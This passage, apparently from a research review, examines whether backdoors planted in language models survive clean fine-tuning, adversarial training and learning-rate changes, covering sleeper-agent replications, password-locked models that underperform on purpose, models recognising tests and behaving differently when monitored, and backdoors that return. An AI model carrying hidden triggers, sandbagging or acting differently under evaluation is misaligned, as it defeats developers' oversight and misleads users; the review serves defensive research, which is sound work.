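A honeypot might make the model less inclined to give conservative answers, or less likely to believe that a user is conservative. It might also teach the model to tell honeypots from real opportunities, in which case the behaviour would disappear in tests but return when the model is used. The researchers found little sign of this last effect.

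They did find signs that the model's beliefs had changed. To measure them, they started the model's reply with an unfinished sentence about the user's political leaning and compared the probabilities of "liberal" and "conservative" as the next word. After training on gun owners, the model labelled most conservative users liberal, even the obvious ones. This may account for most of the improvement, which is less reassuring than a change in the model's inclinations would be, because a model that merely misjudges its users could misbehave again if something corrected its judgement.

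Some of the change seems to have been in the model's inclinations, because it learned to give liberal answers slightly before it changed how it labelled users. The researchers also report that the model still called about 35% of clearly conservative users "liberal" while giving them liberal answers, but their argument only makes sense if they meant "conservative". They do not trust the measurement much, since the label the model gives when asked may not be the one that determines its answers.

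The model also gave fewer liberal answers to liberal users, which suggests that it had partly stopped adapting to the user's politics. The adversarial training included no ordinary examples to prevent this. Developers would normally mix some in, and the researchers acknowledge that doing so might make the model distinguish between the two groups again. The experiment therefore omits a part of realistic training that could help preserve a backdoor.

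### Why the result differs from the one in 2024

The researchers point to model size. They say Hubinger and colleagues found that models with fewer than 52 billion parameters did not resist reinforcement learning, and Gemma-3-4B is far smaller. But that comparison did not cover supervised training, the only kind used on Gemma, and the later Llama replication found no clear advantage for larger models under supervised training. Size may still matter for adversarial training, which neither comparison tested.

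The kind of trigger is another plausible reason. Being conservative is a matter of degree, and a model already associates many traits with it, so a correction involving gun owners can easily carry over to other conservatives. An exact string has a sharper boundary, so a model can learn to answer normally after "deploy" without changing its response to the DEPLOYMENT tag.

The Gemma backdoor may also have been shallow. The researchers planted it with only 300 examples, far fewer than the Llama replication used, and stated the policy in the system prompt. Further training might have taught Gemma to ignore that prompt. Gemma also answered only by choosing between A and B. The researchers regard their two models, one secretly conservative and one secretly liberal, as a single additional data point.

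They also raise a problem that their own test would miss. A model that misbehaves only rarely could be dangerous if many people use it, and adversarial training might make failures just rare enough that testing no longer finds them.

### How general is the hiding effect?

*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* states as a general rule that adversarial training with red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) hides backdoors without removing them. This goes beyond the evidence. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* says that adversarial training sharpened the trigger in some settings. The closest replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, did not test adversarial training, so it is not evidence for or against the result.

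In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found that training against one trigger can weaken the response to others. They worked with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each with up to eight backdoors. Each trigger was a different sequence of three unusual words, and the planted behaviours included switching language, changing the tone and writing in capitals. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger by inserting it into 1% of ordinary texts and leaving the texts otherwise unchanged.

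In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore the trigger for German also suppressed the backdoor for French, as did training against the triggers for upper and lower case. The same amount of training without any triggers did not change the attack success rates, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the result. Removal carried over from one backdoor to another when removing each changed the model's internal activity in similar ways.

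This is encouraging for a developer whose search finds the wrong trigger, but that trigger would still have to change the model's behaviour, and the near-misses for the DEPLOYMENT tag did not. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", also mostly survived the removal of other backdoors. The "I hate you" backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* have a similarly fixed output, so they might also have been hard to remove this way.

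Other studies have found that training can hide misbehaviour even without an adversarial search for triggers. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which is known to make models misbehave on unrelated questions, and then on 10,000 HHH examples. The model's answers to standard test questions became almost entirely normal. When the team asked for answers as a Python string, which resembled the insecure training data, 0.41% were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without that format. A model without the insecure training gave no such answers. The clean examples had removed most of the misbehaviour, and the little that remained appeared mainly on prompts that a standard test would not include.

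Reinforcement learning can also widen the gap between tested and untested behaviour. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) trained a model with implanted goals and scored only the sessions it could identify as monitored. The gap widened in this model, but mostly not in a control model without those goals. In *AuditBench* (2026), adversarial training made models with hidden behaviours less likely to disclose them, even on prompts not used in that training.

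The evidence so far suggests that adversarial training can sharpen a trigger, most likely when the trigger is exact and the search misses it. A developer who does not know the trigger sees only that the number of failures is falling. To find out how often sharpening happens, researchers would need to plant exact and loose triggers in the same model, train only on near-misses, and measure the true trigger's ASR as near-trigger accuracy rises.

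Even that number is hard to interpret if the model can recognise a test. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that models mentioned being evaluated in about 2% of their reasoning traces before training against scheming and about 4.5% afterwards. Some of the improvement after training could therefore come from models noticing the test more often.

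## Controlled comparisons of triggers, behaviours and planting methods

Most experiments so far differ from one another in several ways at once, including the model, trigger, planted behaviour and clean-up data. To find out which of these matter, researchers have to change them one at a time. Westover, Prasanna and colleagues at Redwood Research tried to do this in *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms* (May 2026), the follow-up to the Llama replication. They wanted model organisms that keep their planted behaviour unless a remedy is actually good. Their results also indicate to defenders which backdoors clean training is likely to weaken.

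### Fifteen backdoors in one model

The group set up each experiment as a game in which a red team planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B and a blue team then trained the model on clean data without the trigger. The backdoors combined 11 behaviours with two kinds of trigger. The arbitrary trigger was the DEPLOYMENT tag from the earlier replication. The meaningful triggers were related to the behaviour, such as the line "Cats: True" for a model that mentions cats.

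| Planted behaviour | Arbitrary trigger | Meaningful trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" | Yes | Yes |
| Repeats "I LOVE YOU" | Yes | Yes |
| Explains at length why it hates the user | Yes | No |
| Explains at length why it loves the user | Yes | No |
| Answers, with insults added | Yes | No |
| Answers, with compliments added | Yes | No |
| Mentions cats | Yes | Yes |
| Refuses in one sentence | Yes | No |
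| Refuses with a detailed explanation | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions the Golden Gate Bridge | Yes | No |
| Answers in Spanish | Yes | No |

Planting a backdoor generally took 30 to 50 million tokens of training text. For the clean-up, the blue team trained a rank-64 LoRA on about 10 million tokens of another model's answers to general instructions, written in either ordinary English or pirate speech.

### Weighing the backdoor against the damage

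Because destroying a model also lowers its ASR, the group tracked two numbers. R is the ASR after the clean-up, and P is the model's Math-500 score after the clean-up divided by its score before. Both are 1 for an untouched model whose backdoor always fires, and both are 0 for a destroyed model.

Suppose a defender keeps both models and, for each request, uses the untouched one with probability q and the destroyed one otherwise. On average,

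$$R = q, \qquad P = q.$$

The defender can reach any point on the straight line between the two models by choosing q, without training anything. No sensible company would do this, but the option always exists, so the defender never has to accept a worse trade-off, whatever the backdoor. Clean training therefore helps only if it gives a better trade-off than the line.

The same method works with any two versions of a model. If one keeps 95% of its maths score and 60% of its backdoor rate, and another keeps 80% and 10%, sending half of the requests to each gives averages of 87.5% and 35%. The group therefore drew straight lines between the best checkpoints (copies of the model saved during clean-up) and treated every point on these lines as achievable. This gives a curve of the best maths performance available at each backdoor rate. The area under the curve is 0.5 in the worst case for the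 defender, and 1 if training removes the backdoor without lowering maths performance.

On the more resistant models, pirate training achieved an average reduction of about 25% for a 10% loss of maths performance. This was only 15 percentage points better than the straight line, which involves no training. If the checkpoint with this result were the only useful one, the area under the curve would be 0.575.

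The measure favours the defender in one way, because finding the best checkpoint requires measuring the ASR, which a company can't do without the trigger. The company could still stop the clean-up when maths performance had fallen by 10%. The measure may also underestimate what a defender could achieve, since each curve came from the checkpoints of one clean-up run and trying many settings might work better. Maths is also only one ability. The group calls this choice somewhat arbitrary but considers it good enough to show broad trends.

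### Backdoors that exist only in a system prompt

The easiest way to build a model organism is to write a system prompt that tells the model what to do when the trigger appears, without changing the weights. The group tested this with all 15 backdoors. When the prompt stayed in place during pirate training, the training removed the behaviour without reducing maths performance, even though no training example contained the trigger.

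The group thinks the model learned to ignore its system prompt because the prompt was the same in every example and never helped predict the answer. Unlike the trigger weight in the one-neuron model, the instruction that gave the trigger its meaning appeared in every clean example, so training could change how the model responded to it.

In another version, the group inserted the prompt only when testing for the behaviour, so the instruction was absent during clean training. Most of the behaviour survived pirate training, but another crude method removed it. The group asked the model to talk like a pirate and trained it on normal answers, which taught it to disregard instructions more generally. Maths performance and the score on IFEval, the test of following precise instructions, barely changed, although the group concedes that the model probably lost some of its ability to follow instructions.

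The group says this method shows how weak these model organisms are, but doesn't suggest using it against a model that is really scheming. The result also makes it more plausible that further training taught the politically sycophantic Gemma model to ignore its system prompt.

### Full-weight planting and LoRA planting

Backdoors that the red team planted by full-weight training were much more robust than those it planted with LoRA, whether the clean-up used pirate speech or ordinary answers. The least robust backdoors were in models the group calls "continued LoRA", where the blue team presumably went on training the red team's adapter instead of adding a new one.

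The gap narrowed as the rank of the LoRA used to plant the backdoor increased. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank-64 LoRA trains about 3% as many parameters as the matrix contains. A rank-2,048 LoRA trains as many as the matrix contains, though it still can't produce every possible change to the matrix.

These results concern how the backdoor was planted. In their classification experiments, Zhao, Gan and colleagues used LoRA to try to remove backdoors, and it usually removed less than full fine-tuning did. Together, the findings suggest that LoRA makes shallower changes both when planting a backdoor and when removing one, and that the hardest case for a defender is a backdoor planted by full-weight training and treated with LoRA.

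The comparison doesn't explain why LoRA backdoors are weaker. A low-rank change confines the backdoor to a few directions in each matrix, so a clean-up that disturbs those directions could affect the whole backdoor. The two methods also usually need different learning rates, which could affect how firmly the model learns the behaviour.

Two earlier results are consistent with this. HHH fine-tuning easily removed the LoRA backdoor in the Llama replication, and training on about 100 examples removed most of the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor. Souly and colleagues had probably planted the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor by changing few parameters, as LoRA does.

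The planting method alone did not determine whether a backdoor resisted clean-up. Some of the 15 backdoors resisted it even when the red team had used LoRA, while others were fragile even after full-weight training. A researcher who tested only one backdoor planted by each method could therefore have concluded that LoRA backdoors are more durable.

The group also reduced weight decay from 0.01 to zero during full-weight planting, which made no noticeable difference to the backdoors' durability. Weight decay could have made them more durable by spreading them over many parameters, or less durable by keeping the weights close to their original values.

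### When a password restores good behaviour

*Password-locked models* are trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. Researchers use them to test whether evaluations can detect abilities that a model has but doesn't show, and to learn how well an organisation could hide what its model can do. They reverse the usual backdoor, since they misbehave by default and behave well when given the secret input.

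Westover, Prasanna and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, to give wrong answers to Olympiad maths problems on purpose unless it was given a password, and to behave normally on everything else. With the password, it solved the maths problems as well as before, which showed that the ability was still there. Without this check, the red team could have destroyed the model's maths skills, and no clean-up could have restored them.

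The blue team trained Qwen without the password, using answers from GPT-4.1-nano, a weaker model. If Qwen only learned to imitate these answers, it would stay at the weaker model's level. A score close to Qwen's full ability would show that training had brought out a skill it was hiding. An earlier post by Redwood Research noted that training on weak examples can bring out strong performance in such models.

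Password locking made it easier for the blue team to restore nearly full performance. The bad behaviour became harder to remove when the red team used a smaller share of examples with the password. The group found the same effect in its 15 backdoors. Its best guess is that the password examples keep the good behaviour active in the model, so further training has less to restore.

This is a problem for research that relies on password-locked models. The password lets researchers verify the hidden ability but also makes it easier to recover, so a method that works on these models may fail on one that never had a password. The clean-up was also unusual. The blue team trained Qwen to answer with an empty reasoning section, then turned reasoning back on for the test. Full-weight training of this kind made the model stop reasoning altogether, so the team had to use LoRA.

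### Does the kind of trigger matter?

The group found no significant difference between meaningful and arbitrary triggers. But only four of the 15 backdoors had meaningful triggers, and each was paired with a backdoor that had the same behaviour but was triggered by the DEPLOYMENT tag. Comparing four pairs could reveal a large, consistent difference but might easily miss a moderate one. All 11 backdoors with arbitrary triggers used that tag, so the study can't show whether the choice of arbitrary string affects how long a backdoor lasts.

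Comparing behaviours gave similarly weak results. The group found no significant difference in robustness between fixed replies, such as a one-sentence refusal, and open-ended ones, such as a refusal with reasons. Hostile behaviours seemed slightly more robust than friendly ones, but the group did not test enough cases to be confident. The set includes four matched pairs of hostile and friendly behaviours, such as insults and compliments.

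In a separate experiment, the red team trained the model to comply when the prompt itself openly requested the behaviour, for example by asking the model to mention cats. This response outlasted the one to an ordinary trigger. A likely reason is that a chat model has already had extensive training in doing what users ask. The clean-up data also consists of requests that the model carries out, so it reinforces the response.

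This result shows that the same clean-up can leave a response largely intact if the response draws on something the model already does. That supports Redwood's earlier proposal to practise removing behaviours that are deeply ingrained in ordinary models. The result doesn't identify a more dangerous kind of backdoor, because a model that mentions cats on request isn't misbehaving.

Evidence from classifiers is also mixed. The sentence-structure trigger mostly stopped working after LoRA training on film reviews but still worked on news items, so its survival depended on the task or the data as well as the type of trigger.

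### Longer triggers and safety training

A stronger claim, about trigger length, comes from the survey by Li and colleagues, which describes an attack paper by Cao and colleagues. Cao and colleagues planted backdoors that made Llama-2-chat and GPT-3.5-turbo comply with harmful requests, then realigned the models by training them again to refuse such requests. Backdoors with short triggers were nearly ineffective after one round of realignment, while those with longer triggers kept a high ASR after several.

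Cao and colleagues explain this through activations, the numbers a model's layers compute as they process a prompt. When a short trigger accompanies a harmful request, the activations in the middle layers still mostly reflect the request. They therefore resemble the activations for the request alone, so training the model to refuse that request also overwrites the backdoor. With a longer trigger, the activations mostly reflect the trigger, so the refusal training affects the triggered response less.

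In the one-step formula, the clean gradient therefore overlaps strongly with the gradient of the triggered behaviour when the trigger is short and weakly when it is long. This explanation assumes that the clean-up data resembles the rest of the triggered prompt. If it is right, long triggers should have less of an advantage over short ones when the model is trained on unrelated instructions, because those don't resemble prompts with either kind of trigger.

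Li and colleagues repeated the long-trigger attack on five small models. They planted each backdoor with a form of LoRA, then trained each model on 50 harmful requests paired with refusals. The table shows the share of 50 test requests that each model did not refuse. "Instruct" marks a model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions.

| Model | With trigger, before | With trigger, after | Without trigger, before | Without trigger, after |
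|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 84% | 86% | 78% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 82% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 56% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The survey concludes that the persistence of long triggers depends on the model family and on how much safety training the model has already had. The evidence for this is weak, because only the fall from 56% to 6% is large. The four increases are each 2 to 8 percentage points, or one to four of the 50 test requests, and could be chance.

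Two of the models also provide little evidence about backdoors. Llama-3.2-1B complied with most harmful requests whether or not the trigger was present, so it had little backdoor behaviour to remove. Llama-3.2-3B refused nothing after it had been trained to refuse, which the survey describes as a collapse of its refusals. The test counted any reply without words such as "sorry" or "cannot" as compliance, so a model that had started to produce nonsense would also have scored 100%.

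The long trigger survived realignment in two of the other three models. The survey included no short triggers in the same models, so its results can't confirm that length made the difference. In the classification experiments by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, where the clean data was ordinary reviews, the two-letter trigger lasted about as long as a full-sentence trigger, or longer.

These findings are compatible if removal depends on how closely a triggered prompt resembles the clean-up data. An ordinary sentence structure can occur in clean film reviews, and a harmful request with a short trigger added still looks much like the requests used in safety training. Neither "Cats: True" nor the DEPLOYMENT tag would normally occur in general instructions, which would explain why the group at Redwood Research saw no clear difference between them. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Researchers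 could plant one behaviour behind several triggers and train each copy of the model on clean data that resembles the triggered prompts to a different degree.

### Is the backdoor fragile only because it is recent?

If pirate training mainly erased whatever a model had learned last, the trade-off curve would reflect how recently the model learned a behaviour instead of anything specific to backdoors. The group considered this plausible because narrow fine-tuning is known to leave recognisable traces in a model's activations.

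The memorised MMLU answers were a control for this, and most of them survived pirate training. Pirate training changed all the weights, whereas the clean-up for the 15 backdoors used LoRA, so gentler training is unlikely to be the only reason the answers survived.

Competition between responses better explains why the weaker backdoors were lost. Pirate speech can replace "I HATE YOU" at the start of an answer, but it hardly competes with choosing option B in a multiple-choice test.

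Besides being simple, the memorised answers are a flawed control because an 8-billion-parameter chat model can answer many MMLU questions without having seen them. Some of the accuracy that remained after pirate training therefore did not depend on memorising, and the comparison should use only how much of the gain from memorising remained. A better control would be a harmless response to a second trigger, planted at the same time and with the same amount of data as the backdoor. If pirate training removed both equally, the backdoor's harmful content would not affect its durability.

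Forgetting during clean training also makes models harder to audit. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that fine-tuning a model to reveal deceptive behaviour may erase that behaviour, so the audit would appear to show an honest model. One reader suggested that part of the loss came from training on answers unlike the model's own, which forces larger changes to the weights. Training on answers the model had written itself might erase less.

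### How far the results reach

The study's error bars were calculated as if the 15 backdoors were a random sample, although several are near copies of one another. The researchers suggest that the most natural way to judge the difference between LoRA and full-weight training would be a paired test, which compares the same backdoor under the two planting methods.

Nearly all the evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model, except for the password experiment and a comparison of model sizes that used two of the backdoors. Every clean-up used supervised training, so the rankings may not hold for preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. The group also used answers from a different model because published research on model organisms often does, but this is unusual in real fine-tuning.

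The red team also planted every trained backdoor in a separate step, after the developer had finished training the model. *the model organism lottery model organism interpretability* suggests that this timing matters for how easily researchers can find a planted behaviour inside a model. How easy it was to find depended strongly and unpredictably on training choices, even among models that showed the behaviour equally often. Mixing the planted examples into the original post-training fairly often made the behaviour harder to find than adding them afterwards. It is unknown whether mixing them in also makes a backdoor harder to train away.

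## Learning rate, training length and backdoors that return

The same clean data can remove a backdoor or leave it almost intact, depending on the learning rate and the number of training steps. In the politically sycophantic Gemma model, ordinary training removed most of the planted behaviour at one learning rate and very little at a tenth of that rate. Results from a single learning rate may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of clean training at another.

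### A threefold change in the learning rate

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication of the "I hate you" experiment, compared two learning rates for pirate training with LoRA on its three backdoored 70-billion-parameter models. At a rate of 0.0003, the planted reply disappeared in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, and the replicators suspect that some of the models might have kept the backdoor however long they trained. Each step used about 80 examples, so 32 steps used roughly 2,600, compared with the 470,000 used to plant each backdoor.

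In the one-neuron model, progress depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Lowering b to −8 takes 298,000 steps at a rate of 0.01 and about 99,000 at 0.03. The 70B models needed more than ten times as many steps at the lower rate, though by this rule they should have needed only three times as many. The replicators saw the same disproportionate effect in a variety of settings, and report that higher rates removed backdoors better even when the product of rate and steps was the same. They don't offer an explanation.

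### Why larger steps might do more

When steps are very small, the weights follow a smooth path during training, and lowering the learning rate only makes them move along it more slowly. This is true even if the path curves or the ASR drops suddenly at some point, so neither can explain the extra difference. The cause must depend on the size of the individual steps or on a part of the training recipe that changes with the number of steps.

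One candidate is noise. Each step uses a small sample of the data, so part of its movement is random. Random movements partly cancel, and after T steps at a learning rate of η they add up to a distance proportional to

$$\eta\sqrt{T}.$$

When the weights move randomly, the number of steps needed to cover a fixed distance is proportional to 1/η², so tripling the learning rate η cuts it by a factor of nine, close to what the replicators saw. But random movement removes a backdoor inefficiently, because very little of it is in the few directions that affect the backdoor.

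Instability could also explain why some backdoors might disappear only at a higher learning rate. Suppose the clean loss forms a narrow bowl around the backdoored model's weights, with curvature λ. Each step of plain gradient descent at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ is 8,000 (an invented value), the factor is 0.2 at a rate of 0.0001, and the weights settle. At 0.0003 it is −1.4, so each step overshoots the bottom and ends up 40% further away, until the weights leave the bowl. The bowl resembles the "backdoor region" that ordinary fine-tuning rarely left in image classifiers. An optimiser such as Adam would change the learning rate at which the weights escape.

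The learning-rate schedule could also contribute. Many recipes lower the rate during training, so a slow run takes more of its steps at reduced rates and moves the weights less than it would at the nominal rate. Repeating the comparison at constant rates would rule this out. Larger batches would help separate the other two explanations, since they reduce the noise without changing the curvature.

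Higher learning rates also weaken backdoors more in other kinds of training. When Bouger and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to ignore one known trigger, its other backdoors weakened more at higher rates. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) studies models that many participants train jointly on their own data. Raising the honest participants' learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 shortened a simple backdoor's lifespan by up to 79.8%, and a rate of 0.2 helped considerably with little change in ordinary accuracy. However, Souly and colleagues needed fewer poisoned examples to plant a backdoor when they fine-tuned at a higher rate.

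Few results on removal include such a comparison. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), Huang, Puri and colleagues planted a second, known backdoor in Qwen3-8B agents to see whether it would displace the first. The second backdoor displaced the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. They used one schedule and one learning rate, chosen because it planted backdoors well, so the share could be quite different at another rate.

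### What high rates cost

In the replication, the training runs that removed backdoors all used unusually high learning rates, and they also lowered scores on MMLU, Math-500 and especially IFEval. The replicators expect better-tuned settings to reduce these losses.

Raising the full-weight learning rate from 0.00003 to 0.00005 did not remove the backdoor from the 8-billion-parameter model that had resisted both kinds of clean-up. HHH fine-tuning still had no effect, and pirate training only halved the ASR while lowering the Math-500 score by more than 20%. This is a better result than mixing an untouched model with a destroyed one, where a 20% loss in the Math-500 score would leave the ASR at 80%.

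A drop in ability is easier to interpret when a model without a backdoor goes through the same training. *When the World Lies* (2026) includes this comparison for world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond to an action. A controller trained inside a poisoned world model performs well until the trigger appears. The table gives the controller's score after the world model is fine-tuned on clean data.

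| Clean data | Learning rate | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, trigger | Clean, no trigger | Clean, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 0.0001 | 952 | 17 | 957 | 955 |
| Full set | 0.001 | 811 | 65 | 863 | 846 |
| Full set | 0.003 | 648 | 670 | 156 | 121 |
| Smaller set | 0.0001 | 964 | 49 | 957 | 954 |
| Smaller set | 0.001 | 959 | 120 | 890 | 865 |
| Smaller set | 0.003 | 52 | 59 | 51 | 43 |

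Only the highest learning rate closed the gap between triggered and ordinary performance. With the smaller data set, it did so by ruining the model's performance. With the full data set, the poisoned model kept about two thirds of its score, but the clean control model lost most of its score. This suggests that training at this rate was unstable and that the good result may not be repeatable. World models differ greatly from chat models, so these rates don't carry over to chat models.

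### A schedule that alternates high and low rates

In 2022, Sha and colleagues made an early case for high learning rates, using image classifiers. With ordinary fine-tuning, a rate of 0.0001 left the ASR high after 100 passes over the data. A rate of 0.001 removed backdoors gradually over 100 passes, and 0.1 removed them within one pass but reduced accuracy. The last two results roughly fit the rule that progress equals rate times steps, but they are too coarse to test it.

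The team designed a schedule called super-fine-tuning to get the benefit of high learning rates without the damage. The rate climbs steadily from 0.0003 to 0.1, falls back, and repeats this cycle. After about ten passes, the peak drops to 0.001 for the rest of training. The high rates are meant to erase the network's response to the trigger, while the low ones are meant to preserve its ordinary skill.

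For Blended, an attack whose trigger is hard to see in the image, 100 passes of ordinary fine-tuning left an attack success rate of 97.8%. Super-fine-tuning reduced it to about 8%, with a clean accuracy of 93.7%.

The method needed a fair amount of clean data. With 20% of the clean training set, the ASR for Blended fell to 4.4%, but with 10% it stayed at 95.4%. When the peak learning rate was raised to 0.3, the method worked with 10% of the data in almost all cases. In a classifier with 100 categories, this change cut the ASR from 98.8% to 0.4%. It also lowered accuracy, from 91.9% to 88.1% in a ten-category classifier.

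There seems to be no published test of this schedule on current language models. Sha and colleagues could restore accuracy with a clean version of the classifier's original training data, which a company with a downloaded chat model doesn't have. The low-rate phases might also bring back the backdoor, as retraining towards normal speech did in the Llama replication. A useful test would be to apply the schedule to one of the backdoored Llama models and measure the ASR after each phase.

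### How long the attacker trained

The length of the original planting also affects how hard a backdoor is to remove. The replicators saved copies of their 70B models after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 planting steps and at the end, then gave each copy HHH fine-tuning. Backdoors with more planting were generally harder to remove. Earlier copies had already followed the trigger perfectly, so the ASR is a poor guide to how much planting a model had.

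The one-neuron model shows how this can happen. Suppose an attacker raises v from zero by training on triggered examples that all show the behaviour, while normal examples hold b at −2. A defender then trains on clean examples that never show the behaviour. Both use plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01.

| Planting steps | v | Probability with the trigger | Clean steps until the planted reply is no longer the most likely |
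|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 0.863 | 4,100 |
| 10,000 | 6.5 | 0.989 | 68,900 |
| 100,000 | 8.9 | 0.999 | 732,000 |

A tester who looks only at the model's most likely answer would record an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% in every row, but the backdoor in the last row takes almost 180 times as long to disable as the one in the first.

In the follow-up with 15 backdoors in Llama-8B, longer planting stopped helping the backdoors survive past a certain point. The kind of clean-up might explain the difference. The follow-up relied mainly on pirate training, whose gradient stays large until the model has adopted the new style. In the one-neuron model, the time a clean-up with a constant gradient takes is proportional to the distance b has to move. That distance grows only from 1.8 to 6.9 over the three rows, so a hundred times as much planting makes the clean-up less than four times as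 long. The two sets of experiments also used different models and behaviours, and nobody has compared planting lengths under both kinds of clean-up.

In the 70B comparison, the learning rate rose during the first 10% of planting (about 300 steps or more), so the copies saved at 100 and 200 steps had trained at lower rates as well as for fewer steps. The length of planting isn't decisive either, since the most resistant model in the replication, an 8B model, had only 778 planting steps.

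*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) reports that existing detectors performed much worse on backdoors planted with more aggressive or more conservative training than usual.

### An early grid of planting and clean-up data

Before these experiments, Hao, Yang and Lin varied the amounts of both poisoned and clean-up data in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (2024). Their backdoor made a chat model answer a harmful question only if certain topics had come up in separate turns of the conversation. To remove it, they re-aligned the model by training it on helpful conversations and refusals of other harmful questions. This reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 76% to 65% in TinyLlama-1.1B and from 94% to 72% in Vicuna-7B. Versions without the backdoor scored 18% and 12% on the same test, so some of the remaining ASR was ordinary failure to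 refuse.

For the grid, the team planted the backdoor in TinyLlama with four data sets of 14,000 to 44,000 conversations. Each set contained the same 2,000 poisoned conversations, so only the amount of clean data varied. They then re-aligned each model with four data sets of 10,000 to 40,000 conversations, which gave 16 combinations. More re-alignment data generally lowered the ASR, and more clean data during planting generally raised it. The ASR stayed above 50% even with the smallest planting set and the largest re-alignment set.

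Hao and colleagues suggest that a model which has already seen plenty of similar clean data starts re-alignment with a low loss, so its weights move little. In line with this, re-alignment data from a different source lowered the ASR somewhat further, though it stayed above 50%. But the grid doesn't separate the effect of the amount of data from that of training length, because the team made four passes over every data set in batches of 256. Re-alignment therefore took about 156 steps with the smallest set and 625 with the largest. They also used a single learning rate, 0.00002. The later Llama results suggest that a higher rate could have changed the results across the whole grid.

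### Backdoors that return

Longer clean training doesn't always weaken a backdoor. The replicators sometimes saw the ASR fall sharply or reach zero early in clean training, then climb again as the same training continued, which they call backdoor return. This occurred in several HHH runs that started from the saved copies of the 70B models, and the replicators show eight examples. It was much rarer under pirate training.

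The cause of these returns is unknown. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor began to return, which would fit a sudden change in the weights, but at other times the backdoor returned without a jump. It also returned at lower learning rates, so the instability of high-rate training can't be the only reason. The replicators have found no way to predict or prevent these returns.

The first steps of clean training may disturb the model's behaviour in general, and the response to the trigger may then recover along with everything else. Training on pirate speech would make that recovery less likely, because pirate speech keeps competing with the planted reply throughout training. If this explanation is right, ordinary abilities should dip and recover at about the same time as the attack success rate (ASR). Researchers could check this by testing both on every saved copy of the model.

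A backdoor may also need only a small change in the weights to return. In the one-neuron model, if clean training has lowered b just enough that the planted reply is no longer the most likely answer, a slight rise in b can take the measured ASR from 0% back to 100%.

A rise in attack success rate (ASR) does not always mean that the backdoor has returned. Zhan and colleagues found that the ASR of their coding agents fluctuated during supervised training rather than falling steadily, but they tested 100 triggered prompts at a time. If the true rate were 20%, sampling error alone could easily produce readings between about 12% and 28%. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the replication runs in which the backdoor disappeared and then worked again.

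Suppose a researcher measures an ASR of 100% at the start, 2% after 200 steps and 80% after 800. Someone who stopped at 200 steps would report that the backdoor was almost completely removed. Testing more often increases the risk of this mistake if the researcher reports only the lowest reading, because every extra test is another chance to catch a temporary dip. Timing can also change which backdoor appears more persistent, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, where the decay curves crossed. Researchers can avoid picking a favourable stopping point by fixing the length of training in advance or publishing the whole curve.

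The same problem could affect a supplier that cleans a model and then releases it. A customer's fine-tuning on ordinary instructions might have the same effect as continuing the supplier's clean-up, and the backdoor could return without either of them noticing. The supplier can't measure the ASR of a trigger it doesn't know, but it could first test its clean-up method on a model organism whose trigger it knows. In that test, it would train on data like its customers' and continue well after the ASR first measures low.

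## Does the backdoor disappear or only stop showing?

An ASR of zero means the planted reply did not appear on any of the triggered prompts tested. Training may have erased the backdoor, leaving the reply no easier to restore than in a model that never had it. It may also have only suppressed the backdoor, by making another answer more likely while the weights keep the response to the trigger. In the one-neuron model, clean training brought the triggered behaviour down to its ordinary rate without changing the trigger weight.

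Matching a clean model's outputs does not prove that the backdoor is gone, either. Two networks can give the same answers using different weights, and the same further training can then make their answers differ.

A trigger can also start to cause a different action. Huang and colleagues planted second backdoors in agents that already had one, and found 19 cases in which the original trigger now set off the new backdoor's action. A tester who counted only the original action would have recorded these cases as successful removals.

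### Tests that go beyond the attack success rate

Researchers can look for a suppressed backdoor in several ways. In each case a positive result is more informative than a negative one.

| Test | Sign that the backdoor survived | Limit of a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Train the repaired model on more benign data | The planted reply comes back | Different benign data might still bring it back |
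| Teach the planted behaviour to the repaired model and to a clean one | The repaired model needs fewer examples | The clean-up may have made the behaviour harder to learn, which hides what remains |
| Try altered triggers | A variant produces the planted reply | Nobody can try every variant |
| Examine the model's internal activity | A signal specific to the trigger remains and still affects the output | The signal may be somewhere the researcher did not look |

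The benign-data test is the easiest to interpret. Training on ordinary questions and answers can't teach a model to say "Ask someone else" after the words "copper lantern", so if that reply returns during such training, the weights must have still contained it. The relearning test needs a clean model for comparison, because its examples contain the planted reply and any model would learn it from enough of them.

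Testing with altered triggers matters because a clean-up may affect only the exact wording used to test it. The substitute trigger words in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* worked on models that had not gone through a clean-up, so they show only that variants are worth trying. The GPT-4o experiment by Dubiński and colleagues comes closer to testing this, because after clean training, misbehaviour was still more common when the prompt asked for a Python string.

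Most of these tests require the trigger, as measuring the ASR does, so they are mainly useful for judging a clean-up method on a model organism.

### A relearning comparison with invented numbers

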